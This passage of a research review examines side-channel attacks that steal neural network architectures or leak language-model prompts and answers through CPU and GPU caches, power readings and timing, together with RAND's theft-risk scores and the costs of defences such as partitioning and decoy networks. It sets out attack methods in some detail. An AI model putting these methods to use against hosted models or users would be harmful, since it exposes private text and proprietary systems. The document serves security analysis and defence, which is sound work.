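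With both changes, preparing all 57,344 sets took 2.4 minutes, with a median success rate of 99.1%. An attacker who knows where the victim's code lies within a page needs to prepare only 896 sets, which took about three seconds. The 19-second attack must have used this knowledge, since preparing every set would have taken longer than the whole attack.

The attacker next had to find the cache set that the signing routine used. The routine handled one secret bit in each pass of a loop, and each pass took about 9,700 clock cycles. It accessed the set at the start of each pass, and again halfway through if the bit was zero. Many accesses were therefore about 4,850 cycles apart, a rate of about 410,000 per second on a 2 GHz processor.

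Zhao and colleagues looked for the right cache set by measuring how strongly the activity in each set repeated at the expected rate, because counting accesses didn't identify it. In one example, the right set had 50 accesses in a tenth of a millisecond and a wrong one had 48, but only the right one had a clear peak at that rate. Their method took 6.1 seconds and succeeded 94.1% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also had to refill the monitored set quickly after each disturbance. Earlier methods arranged the attacker's lines in a careful order, which took about 2,800 or 6,000 cycles. Zhao and colleagues instead read all the lines at overlapping times, which took about 1,100. In a test on Cloud Run with an access every 2,000 cycles, their method detected 84.1% of the accesses, compared with 15.4% and 6.0% for the earlier methods.

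### From a signature to a neural network

These timings are fast enough for Cache Telepathy, which checked the cache every 2,000 cycles. The noise may also be manageable. On a 2 GHz processor, the Cache Telepathy trace with three blocks and 11 strips would last about 13 milliseconds. In that time, at the average rate on Cloud Run, other programs would access each monitored set about 150 times, compared with about four on the quiet machine. But the trace has about 13,000 checks, so these accesses would cause false signals in little more than 1% of them.

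Calls to OpenBLAS's copying routines produce dense clusters of signals, so the attacker could probably discard most isolated signals. The routines also run in regular loops, which might let the attacker find their cache sets by frequency, as Zhao and colleagues did. This estimate is rough, though, because it assumes the noise is spread evenly over time, but other customers' programs are likely to use the cache in bursts.

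A network's architecture is in one way an easier target than a nonce, because it stays the same and the attacker can compare many recorded runs. A nonce changes with every signature, so the attacker has only one chance to read each one. But a candidate architecture takes longer to check than a recovered key. The attacker can test a key immediately on a signature, but may have to train the architecture, which takes days.

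Not knowing the victim's software could hinder an attacker more than the noise does. Zhao and colleagues' attacker knew exactly which program the victim ran. The operator of a private model has no reason to publish which library and version it uses, although Yan and colleagues point out that cloud services support well-known public frameworks, which rely on a few popular libraries.

DeepCache would also need new preparation, because the operators in its database would leave different traces on a server with a different cache. The attacker could rent a similar server and record the operators there, but noise could still disturb any of the 64 cache sets that DeepCache monitors.

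### What cloud providers have changed

Zhao and colleagues write that cloud companies have switched off memory de-duplication between customers. Flush+Reload therefore can't work between customers, and neither can DeepRecon or the same group's 2020 attack on MalConv and ProxylessNAS-CPU, which depend on it. Both attacks could still work between users sharing one operating system. Hong and colleagues mention an attacker who has an ordinary account on a computer and spies on its other users, as might happen on a university's shared server.

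Cache Telepathy can use Prime+Probe instead of Flush+Reload. Prime+Probe worked as well as Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS but far worse on MKL. A change that providers made for general security reasons therefore protects networks that run on MKL much better than those that run on OpenBLAS.

Providers also generally prevent different customers from using the same core at the same time, according to Zhao and colleagues. This rules out DeepCache's attack on the first-level cache, which requires the attacker to run on the victim's core. DeepCache's attack on the last-level cache used huge pages, which customers' containers on Cloud Run can't obtain. An attacker there would have to find the addresses it needs using small pages, which Zhao and colleagues' faster search makes practical.

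Zhao and colleagues report that Amazon's white paper on the security of EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, describes Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical. İnci and colleagues carried out such an attack on EC2 in 2015, but their method needed huge pages, an inclusive cache and plenty of time, so it no longer suits modern clouds.

The Cloud Run experiment is strong evidence against Amazon's general claim, because the attack worked under production noise with none of those advantages. Zhao and colleagues attacked only Google's service, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about EC2. They expect their methods to work on any modern Intel server with a non-inclusive last-level cache, and write that products from Amazon and Microsoft may be vulnerable too. In their laboratory, they also prepared sets on Ice Lake-SP, a newer generation of Intel server processor.

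### The malicious browser extension

Hong and colleagues motivate DeepRecon with a scenario that doesn't involve a cloud. In it, a browser extension spies on an antivirus program and reveals the architecture of the program's neural network. The attacker then trains a similar network on public examples of malware and harmless software, and uses it to design malware that the antivirus program will miss.

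An ordinary browser extension would struggle to watch the cache. DeepRecon depends on the processor's flush instruction, and extensions are normally written in JavaScript, which runs inside the browser's sandbox and offers no such instruction. The attacker could persuade the user to install a separate program alongside the extension, but that would already put the attacker's software on the machine, which is much of what the malware was meant to achieve.

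The antivirus program must also use a library whose pages the attacker can share. Hong and colleagues consider this easy, but a commercial program may come with its own copy of the framework or have the code built in. The attacker would then have to find that file and have permission to read it.

The attacker seems to have an easier option. If the neural network runs on customers' computers, the attacker can usually get the antivirus program as a customer and install it on its own machine. It can then test as many files as it likes without alerting the victim, and examine the program's files and memory directly. If the network runs on the antivirus company's servers instead, the customer's cache holds no trace of it. The scenario makes most sense for a program the attacker can't obtain, such as one a company built for its own use.

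### Cache attacks among the ways to steal a model

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts about protecting the weights of advanced AI models. The report's scores estimate how likely one attempt is to succeed against an average technology company with only common security measures. They run from 1, a chance of up to 20%, to 5, a chance of more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

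| Route | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime group or insider | State agency, standard operation | State agency, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Recovering weights through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Training a copy through queries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting software that lacks updates | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
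| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Of the 38 routes that RAND scored, only two rank below side channels: planting a secret weakness in an access-control system and seizing the site by military force. RAND estimates that even a top-priority operation, with about 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to a billion dollars, would have only a 40 to 60% chance of succeeding with a side channel.

These scores are only a rough guide to cache attacks, because the category also includes electromagnetic, optical and acoustic signals. Side channels were also among the routes the experts disagreed about most. RAND counted an attempt as a success even if it only brought the thief closer to the weights. Many of the experts thought a side channel could not leak a full set of weights, because there is too much data and the channel is too slow.

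RAND considers it more realistic to steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. Zhao and colleagues' attack on a signing key is close to this kind of theft. Although it did not involve neural networks, it may matter more to a company guarding its weights than an attack that recovers layer sizes.

The scores also concern weights, which take up terabytes in the largest models. An architecture takes up very little space, so a slow channel is less of a limitation. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cover algorithmic secrets, including new architectures. They judge side channels more feasible against these secrets than against weights, especially for stealing the keys and passwords that protect the secrets.

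Other routes become easier for the same reason. A thief can learn a design from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and many employees need to know it. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about staff who talk too freely, take bribes or leave for a competitor. A thief who steals the weights may not need to steal the architecture separately, since RAND notes that the weights' structure might reveal it.

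### Real thefts and leaks

RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and doesn't connect either leak with a side channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 American indictment over an alleged plan to steal AI technology. The indictment accuses an employee of a large technology firm of uploading confidential technical information and leaving to start a company.

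Side-channel attacks have long been used outside research laboratories. RAND's examples include American intelligence officers who used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine. None of the examples involves stealing a neural network, and RAND describes side-channel attacks on AI models as still at an early stage.

A successful cache attack might also never become public. RAND warns that known cases are only some of those that occur, and that most advanced operations continue for years before anyone discovers them.

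## Do the attacks reach GPUs and large language models?

DeepRecon, Cache Telepathy and DeepCache all targeted networks that did their arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Companies run most large networks, including large language models, on GPUs, and a separate GPU has its own memory and caches. An attacker who watches the processor's cache can't see matrix multiplications that run on the GPU. To watch the GPU's cache instead, the attacker needs a program that can access the GPU, but another customer may have rented the whole device.

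### What stays on the processor

The RTX 3080, one of the desktop GPUs that Zhang, Cai and colleagues attacked in *Invalidate+Compare* (2024), has 68 small processing units. Each has a private first-level cache, and all share a 5-megabyte second-level cache. These caches hold copies of the GPU's own memory. Cache Telepathy counts the blocks of a matrix multiplication through the CPU's cache, so it would find almost nothing to count when a GPU does the multiplication.

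DeepRecon watches the framework's functions instead. Even when a GPU does the arithmetic, the framework has to run some code on the processor to start each operation. Hong and colleagues therefore claim that their method doesn't depend on which hardware does the arithmetic. Their published counts come from a laptop processor, so for GPUs this is a prediction.

The prediction is reasonable for the number and order of the layers, with some conditions. The framework may contain a separate GPU version of a function, and the attacker would have to monitor that one. Nvidia's software lets a program record a series of operations once and replay them with a single command. A victim that used this feature would not call the framework's functions for every layer during a replay.

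Layer sizes are harder to get. The processor normally queues operations for the GPU and carries on without waiting for the results, so the time between two calls is a poor measure of how long a layer takes. DeepRecon's counts don't depend on those times, but the same group's 2020 attack relied on them to infer layer sizes.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *I Know What You Said*. They used Flush+Reload to detect accesses to the table where a language model looks up each word, and tried the attack on ten programs that run language models on personal computers. It worked on all ten when they ran entirely on the CPU. When the programs also used a GPU, it still worked on nine, because they leave the look-up to the CPU. It failed on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which moves the look-up to the GPU.

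This attack monitors data, while DeepRecon monitors code, so the result doesn't show whether DeepRecon would work. But it shows that a processor cache reveals only the work done on the processor, and that the choice of software can change which work is done there. Calling DeepRecon "independent of the hardware" is therefore too strong.

### Watching a GPU from its neighbour

Large servers often contain several GPUs with fast links between them. Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022), in *Spy in the GPU-box*, studied Nvidia's DGX-1, which has eight Tesla P100 GPUs. A program on one GPU can store data in the memory of another GPU directly linked to the first.

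Nvidia doesn't document where such data goes in the caches, so Dutta and colleagues measured it. They found that the GPU whose memory holds the data also caches it, even when a different GPU reads it. An attacker on GPU B can therefore fill slots in GPU A's second-level cache without running anything on GPU A. The attacker then times its reads across the link. In one test, a hit took about 630 cycles and a miss about 950.

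The rest of the attack is Prime+Probe, on a cache with 2,048 sets of 16 lines each. The attacker needs no huge pages or special privileges. Dutta and colleagues first used it to recognise six ordinary programs, including a matrix multiplication and a histogram calculation. A classifier trained on earlier traces of the same programs identified the right one in about 99.9% of 7,200 tests.

They also attacked a small neural network with a single hidden layer while it was training to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker monitored 1,024 cache sets and counted the misses.

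| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average misses per cache set |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The averages differ enough to distinguish these four networks if the counts vary little from run to run, but Dutta and colleagues report neither the variation nor a success rate. They call the attack preliminary.

An attacker would struggle to apply the table to an unknown network. The number of misses did not double even though the layer grew eightfold, and each doubling in layer size added a different number of misses (1,193, then 1,898, then 1,453). This makes it hard to estimate the size of a layer with, say, 300 neurons. A second hidden layer would presumably add misses too, so a high count could mean a wider network or a deeper one. A longer training run would also raise the count, although the trace over time showed how many passes the network made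 through its training data.

The experiment also ran on a machine with little other activity. It shows that a program on one GPU can spy on another GPU through a cache, but it falls well short of recovering a neural network's architecture.

### Taking turns on one GPU

Programs that share a single GPU usually take turns instead of running side by side. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary program touches nearly every cache set during its turn, so a Prime+Probe attacker learns almost nothing from seeing that the victim used a given set.

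Timing is unreliable as well, because the GPU changes its clock speed. On the RTX 3080, a cache hit at top speed takes about 530 cycles, about the same as a miss at roughly a quarter of that speed. Zhang and colleagues avoided timing the cache by using an instruction that deletes a line from the second-level cache without saving it to memory.

1. The attacker writes a new value to an address of its own. The new value sits in the cache, while the GPU's memory still holds the old one.
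2. The victim takes its turn.
3. The attacker deletes the line from the cache and reads the address again.

If the attacker reads the old value, the line was still in the cache and the new value was lost with it. If the attacker reads the new value, the victim's data had already pushed the line out, which made the GPU save the value to memory. The attacker prepares seven such lines in a set and counts how many the victim displaced, which gives a score from 0 to 7 for how heavily the victim used the set.

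Zhang and colleagues used these scores to identify the websites a person visited and the keys they pressed on an on-screen keyboard. Both attacks targeted Nvidia desktop GPUs, and neither involved a neural network. *Invalidate+Compare* gives one set of scores per turn, and nearly all turns lasted longer than a millisecond. A modern GPU can compute many layers of an ordinary network in that time, so the attacker would see their combined effect and struggle to tell the layers apart.

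The attacker may not need to install a program. *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (2024) describes attacks that start when someone visits a web page. Browser code can evidently observe a GPU's cache, although it can't flush the processor's. One attack recovered a complete AES key from an encryption service on the GPU in six minutes, and another recovered the timing of keystrokes. None of the case studies recovered a model.

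Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature lets tenants share a large data-centre GPU without taking turns. It divides the GPU into several instances, each with its own part of the second-level cache, which should stop tenants from competing for the same cache sets. But *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) presents a side-channel attack on this partitioning, so dividing the cache doesn't guarantee that tenants can't observe each other.

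The strongest published results for recovering neural networks from shared GPUs come from attacks that exploit how the GPU divides its time between programs, rather than its caches. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, an attack called Leaky DNN recovered a network's architecture, including the dimensions of its layers, from delays that occur when the GPU switches between programs. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 94.40% for recovering neural networks, which fell to 73.74% with noise. The F1 score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the attack found.

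### What a language model's cache traces reveal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of values that represents the token in the rest of the network. In TinyLlama, a small open model, the embedding table has 32,000 rows of 4 kilobytes each. For token 500, the program reads row 500.

A language model's embedding look-up reads an address that depends on the text, unlike a dense matrix multiplication. An attacker who can tell which row of the embedding table the program read can therefore identify the token it processed. The model also looks up each token it generates, so the look-ups reveal the answer as well as the prompt.

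Gao and colleagues turned this into a complete eavesdropping attack that sends no queries. The attacker's program opens the same model file as the victim, so the two share memory, and uses Flush+Reload to watch one address in every row of the table.

The prompt and the answer leave different traces. A model processes the whole prompt at once, so the attacker sees a burst of tokens in scrambled order. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, in order and at a regular rate. False signals therefore tend to fall between the regular ones, and missed tokens leave gaps. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to use these patterns to correct errors in the recovered answer, and another to put the prompt's tokens into a sensible order using that answer.

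They attacked five models with about 3 to 10 billion weights each. Measured in changed characters, the recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2% on average, and the recovered prompts by 17.3%. Prompts were harder to recover because the tokens in a long prompt can be arranged in so many orders. For one model, the recovered prompts averaged 209 tokens and were only 32.2% similar to the originals.

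Gao and colleagues emphasize a second score, which compares meanings and averaged 98.0% for the prompts. This score overstates how well the attack recovers prompts, because an answer usually reveals what the question was about. The second language model scored 96.9% when they gave it both the prompt's tokens and the recovered answer, and still scored 91.5% with the answer alone. Much of the apparent success with prompts therefore comes from recovering the answers.

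This is a serious leak of users' text, but it doesn't help anyone steal the model. The attacker has to be able to open the model file, which contains the weights, and so could just copy it.

### A processor watching Apple's GPU

Moving the look-up to a separate GPU defeats this attack, but some GPUs are on the same chip as the processor. In Apple's M1, the two share an 8-megabyte system-level cache. *SLAC* shows that a program on the processor can use this cache to monitor the GPU's activity at the level of individual cache sets.

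Data the processor reads goes into its own second-level cache first, so the processor can't fill the shared cache directly. The attacker loads a large group of addresses, then a second group that pushes the first into the shared cache. Filling the cache this way takes about 7 milliseconds, and checking the result takes another 5. An attacker who can also run programs on the GPU can fill the cache in 0.7 milliseconds, with less noise.

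In TinyLlama, each row of the embedding table falls into one of 128 groups of cache sets. The attacker considers only the 3,000 most common tokens, so each group holds about 23 of them. To choose among them, the attacker runs its own copy of the same language model and picks the token that best continues the text so far.

The study tested TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, which has 350 million weights, with questions about 1,000 diseases and 100 company shares. The attacker had a list of the possible names.

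| What the attacker recovers | TinyLlama, processor only | TinyLlama, with GPU access | GPT-2 Medium, processor only | GPT-2 Medium, with GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in the prompt | 76.3% | 91.5% | 78.2% | 93.4% |
| Share in the prompt | 80.5% | 94.2% | 81.2% | 94.8% |
| Tokens of the answer, diseases | 70.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Tokens of the answer, shares | 73.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 88.9% |

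The abstract gives the best results, 94.8% and 88.9%, but does not mention that both require access to the GPU. An attacker with access only to the processor reached at most 81.2% for names in prompts and 85.3% for tokens in answers.

The attacker also has to check the cache soon after the look-up, because in an ordinary run the later layers would quickly overwrite its traces. TinyLlama's 1.1 billion weights take up about 2.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the GPU reads them through the same 8-megabyte cache.

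The other victim in *SLAC* was a graph neural network, which makes predictions about linked items such as the members of a social network. Using only the processor, an attacker who could query the model recovered at least 90.5% of the links in each of five datasets. These links are data the network works on, so this attack did not target the architecture either.

Recovering an architecture this way would be difficult because one round of filling and checking the cache takes about 12 milliseconds, while Cache Telepathy checked its targets roughly once per microsecond. An attacker who repeated the measurement could observe a different operation each time but could not follow the loops inside a matrix multiplication.

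### Accelerators inside the processor

Some processors have their own hardware for neural networks, so a program on the same core can again attack the arithmetic. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) attacks Intel's AMX, the matrix unit that Dizani and colleagues used to find zero weights. AMX switches off parts of itself when idle to save power, and switching them back on can add up to 20,000 cycles to a single instruction.

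The attacker runs its own AMX instruction and times it. If the instruction is fast, some program on that core used the AMX unit recently. This is a timing attack but not a cache attack, because the delay comes from the power supply to the unit.

The attack works on networks that do different amounts of computation for different inputs. Some networks have early exits, which let them stop after a few layers if the prediction is confident enough. Others are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only some of several sub-networks. Kalyanapu and colleagues detected early exits in an image network with 99.72% accuracy and identified the chosen expert in a transformer with 100% accuracy.

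They also inferred whether a given input had been in a transformer's training data, with 81% accuracy. A network tends to be more confident about inputs it saw in training, so it exits early on them more often. All of these results concern the path an input takes through a network. The attacker doesn't learn the number or size of the layers.

### Transformer structure from power and temperature

The closest result to stealing a language model's architecture on a GPU is *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which uses the GPU's power consumption and temperature instead of caches or timing. Language models are usually transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which relate every token to the others. *Energon* inferred the number of layers and heads from the power and temperature measurements.

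Nvidia's monitoring tool reports both figures to ordinary users. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this is a risk even when tenants have separate parts of one GPU, because the sensors measure the whole device. They also write that newer GPUs often block access to the performance counters that earlier attacks used.

They recorded seven readings per second for two minutes while an Nvidia A40 ran a transformer continuously. Larger models used more power and heated the GPU faster. They then trained a small neural network to classify the recordings.

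The classifier always identified the number of heads in nine transformers that the researchers built themselves. It then identified the number of layers correctly in every test for models with 8 or 32 heads, and in 96.25% of tests for those with 16. For eight public language models from four families, it found the right family in 89% of cases on average. Within the two families with several members, it always found the right model. For eight public image transformers, it found the right family in 84.75% of cases on average.

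These are good results for recognising a model from a list. But like DeepRecon's decision trees, the classifier can give only answers it saw in training, so it would have to label an 18-layer model as having 6, 12, 24, 32 or 48 layers. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they trained it to detect known designs.

The signal also persisted when other programs ran on the same GPU. With a matrix multiplication running alongside the victim, the average for language-model families was still 89.25%.

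### What is a transformer's architecture worth?

An attacker has much less to discover about a standard transformer than about an unusual image network, because the transformer repeats the same layer throughout and a few numbers determine its shape.

GPT-2 Medium illustrates this. Let d be the length of each token's embedding, L the number of layers and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The attention part of each layer has four matrices of d by d weights. The other part of the layer expands the d values to 4d and then reduces them again, which takes another 8d² weights. Ignoring small constants, the whole model therefore has

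12 × L × d² + V × d

weights. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, an embedding length of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257. The formula gives 302 million weights in the layers and 51 million in the embedding table, 353 million in total, which agrees with the published size of 0.35 billion. Three numbers account for nearly the whole model. The number of heads divides up the work inside each layer but doesn't change the total.

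Designers also tend to choose from the same few values. The eight public language models in *Energon* use only four layer counts, four head counts and three embedding lengths, which makes 48 combinations, whereas VGG-16 had trillions of candidates before the attack. Two pairs of the eight models share all three numbers, although different groups trained them on different data.

Repeated layers also help the attacker, who would only need to measure one and count the rest. But an attacker gains less from stealing an architecture that is easier to guess, and queries can already reveal the embedding length of some production models.

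An attacker may not need every detail of the design either. Chaudhuri and colleagues built three substitutes for a small translation model. All three had the right numbers of layers and heads, but each used a different width for the expanding part of its layers. They scored 93.5, 93.08 and 93.53 on a measure of translation quality, so a wrong width made almost no difference. This is only one small model, but it suggests that an approximate design is often good enough.

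The stolen numbers were also used to build substitutes with the same architecture as two image transformers. Adversarial examples made on these substitutes fooled the transformers in about 93% of cases on average. The experiment didn't test substitutes with a different architecture, so it doesn't show how much of this success came from knowing the right architecture.

Training a large language model costs much more than choosing its layer sizes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. A thief who learned the number of layers would still have to pay a similar amount to train the model.

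Secrecy matters more when a model departs from the standard design. A company may have found a better form of attention, or a better way to divide a network into experts and choose among them. A competitor could use such an idea in its own models without stealing any weights. But a count of layers and heads would not reveal the idea, nor would most of the measurements in the GPU attacks. The attacker would need a trace detailed enough to show an unfamiliar operation, and a way to interpret it.

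### Models served by the largest companies

No published cache attack appears to have recovered the architecture of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) running on GPUs. The only architectural detail that GPU cache attacks have recovered is the size of one hidden layer, out of four possible sizes, in a network that reads digits.

A very large model typically occupies all the GPUs in a server, and often in several servers, so an attacker has no neighbouring GPU to run a program on. The server also processes many customers' requests together, so it would be difficult to isolate the trace of a single run. An attacker might still share the host processor and try to count function calls as DeepRecon does, but nobody has reported doing this to a model served this way.

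## What stops these attacks, and at what cost?

A cache attack fails if the attacker and victim stop sharing memory and cache, if the attacker can't time its reads precisely, or if the trace no longer depends on the architecture. Researchers have proposed defences of each kind, but many come from work on cryptography, so their effect on the speed of a neural network is often unknown.

### Separate memory and separate cache slots

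A network's owner can block Flush+Reload by giving the network a private copy of the framework and the matrix library. The operating system must also leave page de-duplication off, as cloud providers already do between customers, or it could merge the private copy with an identical one that the attacker has loaded. Private copies use extra memory but shouldn't slow the arithmetic. They stop DeepRecon, but not an attacker who uses Prime+Probe, which worked as well as Flush+Reload against OpenBLAS.

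To block Prime+Probe, the operator has to keep the attacker and the victim out of each other's cache slots. Yan and colleagues suggest Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which can reserve part of every set in the last-level cache for one application. If a set has twelve slots, the operator might give the victim eight and everyone else four. The attacker can then fill only those four, and the victim's lines never displace the attacker's.

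In this example, the victim gets two thirds of the cache and everyone else shares the remaining third, so programs that need more than their share must fetch more data from main memory. With twelve slots, at most twelve customers can have separate partitions. Mohammadi and colleagues list lower performance on shared systems as a drawback of partitioning but give no figure.

CAT doesn't block Flush+Reload. It limits where a program can place new lines, but the program can still read lines in someone else's slots. If the victim has loaded a line of a shared library, the attacker's reload is still fast. The operator therefore needs both partitioning and private copies. On newer Intel servers, the partition would also have to cover the snoop filter, the directory through which Zhao and colleagues observed another customer's activity on Google's cloud.

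Yan and colleagues mention two further designs that would need new hardware. PLCache lets a program lock its lines in the cache, and SHARP avoids replacing lines that another core is using. Yan's team expects "moderate performance degradation" from such designs but didn't measure it.

Page colouring lets an operating system separate programs in the cache without new hardware, by giving each program only memory that maps to certain cache sets. Hong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that defences like these had not spread widely, or had remained optional, because they slow programs down.

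### Caches that scramble addresses

In an ordinary cache, a fixed rule assigns each address to a set. A Prime+Probe attacker uses this rule to find a group of its own addresses that map to the same set as the victim's line. CEASER, another design on Yan and colleagues' list, chooses the set from an encrypted form of the address, so neighbouring lines end up in unrelated sets. The attacker can still find such a group by trial and error, so CEASER periodically changes its encryption key and moves the lines to new sets, which should make the old group useless.

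The defence works only if the key changes before the attacker has found and used a group. Researchers later published faster search methods, which force the cache to change its key more often and so spend more time moving lines. They also found a flaw in the original cipher. It used only linear operations, so two addresses that compete for a set under one key compete under every key, and the attacker can keep using the same group. Newer designs use a stronger cipher or give each part of the cache its own mapping.

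Changing the key partway through a run would cut the trace short. But since the architecture stays the same, the attacker could record more runs and piece the fragments together.

Mohammadi and colleagues write that remapping addresses also neutralises Flush+Reload. This seems doubtful, because the attacker flushes and reloads a shared line by its address and doesn't need to know which cache set the cipher has placed it in.

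### Coarser clocks and alarms

The survey by Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland describes defences that limit how often a program may read the clock, or that round the time it gets. Suppose the clock advances only once every 1,000 cycles. On Yarom and Falkner's machine, a read from main memory takes about 280 cycles, so the clock would tick during about 28% of these reads. A read from the last-level cache takes about 70 cycles, so the clock would tick during about 7% of them.

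With a coarse clock, an attacker would learn little from a single measurement about whether the victim used a cache line. But the attacker can average recordings of many runs of the same network, provided it can align them. It can also make its own clock by having a second thread count in a loop. A coarse clock therefore makes the attack slower and noisier, but it also prevents legitimate programs from timing events precisely.

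Other defences try to detect the attack. CacheShield, one of the tools in the Maryland survey, monitors the victim's cache misses and processor cycles and raises an alarm when a value calculated from them passes a threshold. The system can then flush the caches or remove the suspicious program. Mohammadi and colleagues report that most such detectors were built for cryptographic programs, and leave adapting them to neural networks for future work.

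That adaptation may be difficult. VGG-16's weights take up about 550 megabytes, far more than any of the caches in these experiments, so the network causes many misses even when nobody is attacking it. The alarm also has to come early, because a single complete run can reveal the order of the layers.

### Decoy networks

A firm that rents part of a server can't redesign the cache, but it can use the software defences that Hong and colleagues proposed, which need no new hardware or changes to the operating system. In one, an extra process runs a tiny network in the same framework as the real one, so the attacker can't tell which network made the function calls it sees.

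Hong and colleagues trained each of three decoys while ResNet50 was running, and attacked ResNet50 ten times per decoy. The table gives the average counts for three of the eight monitored functions.

| Decoy | Convolutions (true: 53) | ReLUs (true: 49) | Merges (true: 16) | Total error | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.9 s |
| One convolution | 368.8 | 47.1 | 687.8 | 1,282 | 23.8 s |
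| One convolution, one ReLU | 360.0 | 394.0 | 676.0 | 1,612 | 23.9 s |
| Two convolutions, two ReLUs, one merge | 414.6 | 715.1 | 782.3 | 2,211 | 26.3 s |

Hong and colleagues write that the defence adds "only" 5.9 to 8.4 seconds, an overhead they call reasonable. Predictions take 33% to 47% longer, so a busy service would need a third to a half more computing capacity. The times in seconds are surprisingly long, because a laptop processor normally runs ResNet50 in well under a second. They may include work such as loading the model, in which case the percentage could be quite different on a server that keeps the model in memory.

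The total error also overstates the protection. With the simplest decoy, the attacker still counts 47 of the 49 ReLUs, and the number of ReLUs was the most informative feature for recognising a network. VGG19 has only 18, so an attacker could still tell the two networks apart. This decoy adds hundreds to the merge count although it contains no merges, which supports the earlier suspicion that other steps also run the function DeepRecon counts as a merge.

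The attacker could subtract the decoy's calls from the total, though averaging more runs alone wouldn't remove them, since the table already shows averages. If the decoy keeps running between predictions, the attacker can measure how often it calls each function while the real network is idle. The simplest decoy adds about 314 convolutions per prediction. If that number varied by six from run to run, subtracting it from a single run would be too imprecise to distinguish 53 convolutions from 50, but over 100 runs the error in the average would fall to about 0.6. The paper doesn't report the actual variation.

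The attacker could also filter calls by duration, since a tiny decoy layer should finish much sooner than most layers of ResNet50. Yan and colleagues used a similar filter against ordinary noise. The owner could respond with larger decoys, which take more computation, or with decoys that start and stop with the real network. Hong and colleagues suggest changing the noise over time, but they tested only an attacker who assumed every call came from the real network.

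### Extra layers and split paths

The second defence by Hong and colleagues changes the network itself. The owner inserts extra layers at random places. Each layer's output has the same dimensions as its input, as in a convolution with 3 by 3 pixel filters, one pixel of padding and a stride of one. To keep the network's answers unchanged, the owner would also have to set the new layers' weights to copy their input exactly, or retrain the network.

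The owner can also split a path that has a shortcut into several paths without one. Each new path calculates part of the original path's sum, and the program can choose the paths at random in each run.

Hong and colleagues applied this defence to the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks. The attack then detected 64.8 convolutions instead of 53, and its total error rose to 29 out of 173. Each prediction took 24.0 seconds, 34% longer than without the defence, yet the attack was disrupted far less than by the decoys. If the added time grew in proportion to the number of blocks, protecting all 16 would take about 51 seconds per prediction, nearly three times the original time.

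Comparing runs should help the attacker against randomly chosen paths, because operations that the network always needs appear in every trace. Permanent extra layers also appear in every trace, so comparing runs would not expose them. They could prevent the attacker from recognising the network as ResNet50 from a list of public networks. But an attacker who copies the extra layers too still has a usable, though slower, design.

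### Changing the matrix multiplication

Cache Telepathy infers layer sizes from the way a library divides matrices into blocks. Yan and colleagues reject turning this blocking off as a defense, because the processor would then have to fetch the same numbers from memory repeatedly. Switching libraries usually changes only the constants the attacker has to learn, since every fast library uses blocks. Intel's MKL is a partial exception because Prime+Probe didn't work on its special routine for small matrices.

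Yan and colleagues also considered giving up a smaller optimisation, copying filters in strips. Without the strips, the attacker would find it harder to count the filters but could still see the other blocks. They conclude that this would make some dimensions only slightly harder to recover.

Smaller matrices give better protection, because the attack finds only a range for a dimension that fits into one or two blocks. Yan and colleagues suggest quantization, which stores each number in fewer bytes. This presumably helps because more numbers fit into a block. They expect quantization to work for the last few layers of a convolutional network, but not for layers with many filters or large inputs.

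Another approach, described in the Maryland survey, keeps the blocks but modifies the matrix multiplication to add randomness to the order of its steps. The program can start on the next layer as soon as the necessary part of the previous one is ready, so the attacker no longer sees one layer finish before another begins. The survey didn't test this defence. According to its designers' security analysis, the number of candidates for VGG-16 rises from 16 to 2²², or about 4.2 million.

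Training every candidate would cost about $600 million instead of about $2,000, at Yan and colleagues' estimate of $144 each. The attack would still rule out most of the original 5.4 trillion possibilities, so a thief with other clues could start from a much shorter list. The survey gives no figure for how much the random order slows the network.

The survey also states that this defence can't stop GANRED, which compares whole traces and doesn't rely on the structure of GEMM. That is plausible, but a random order would make the victim's trace differ from run to run, which should disturb the comparison too. An attacker would probably have to average many traces of the victim and of each trial network. The survey reports no experiment that settles this.

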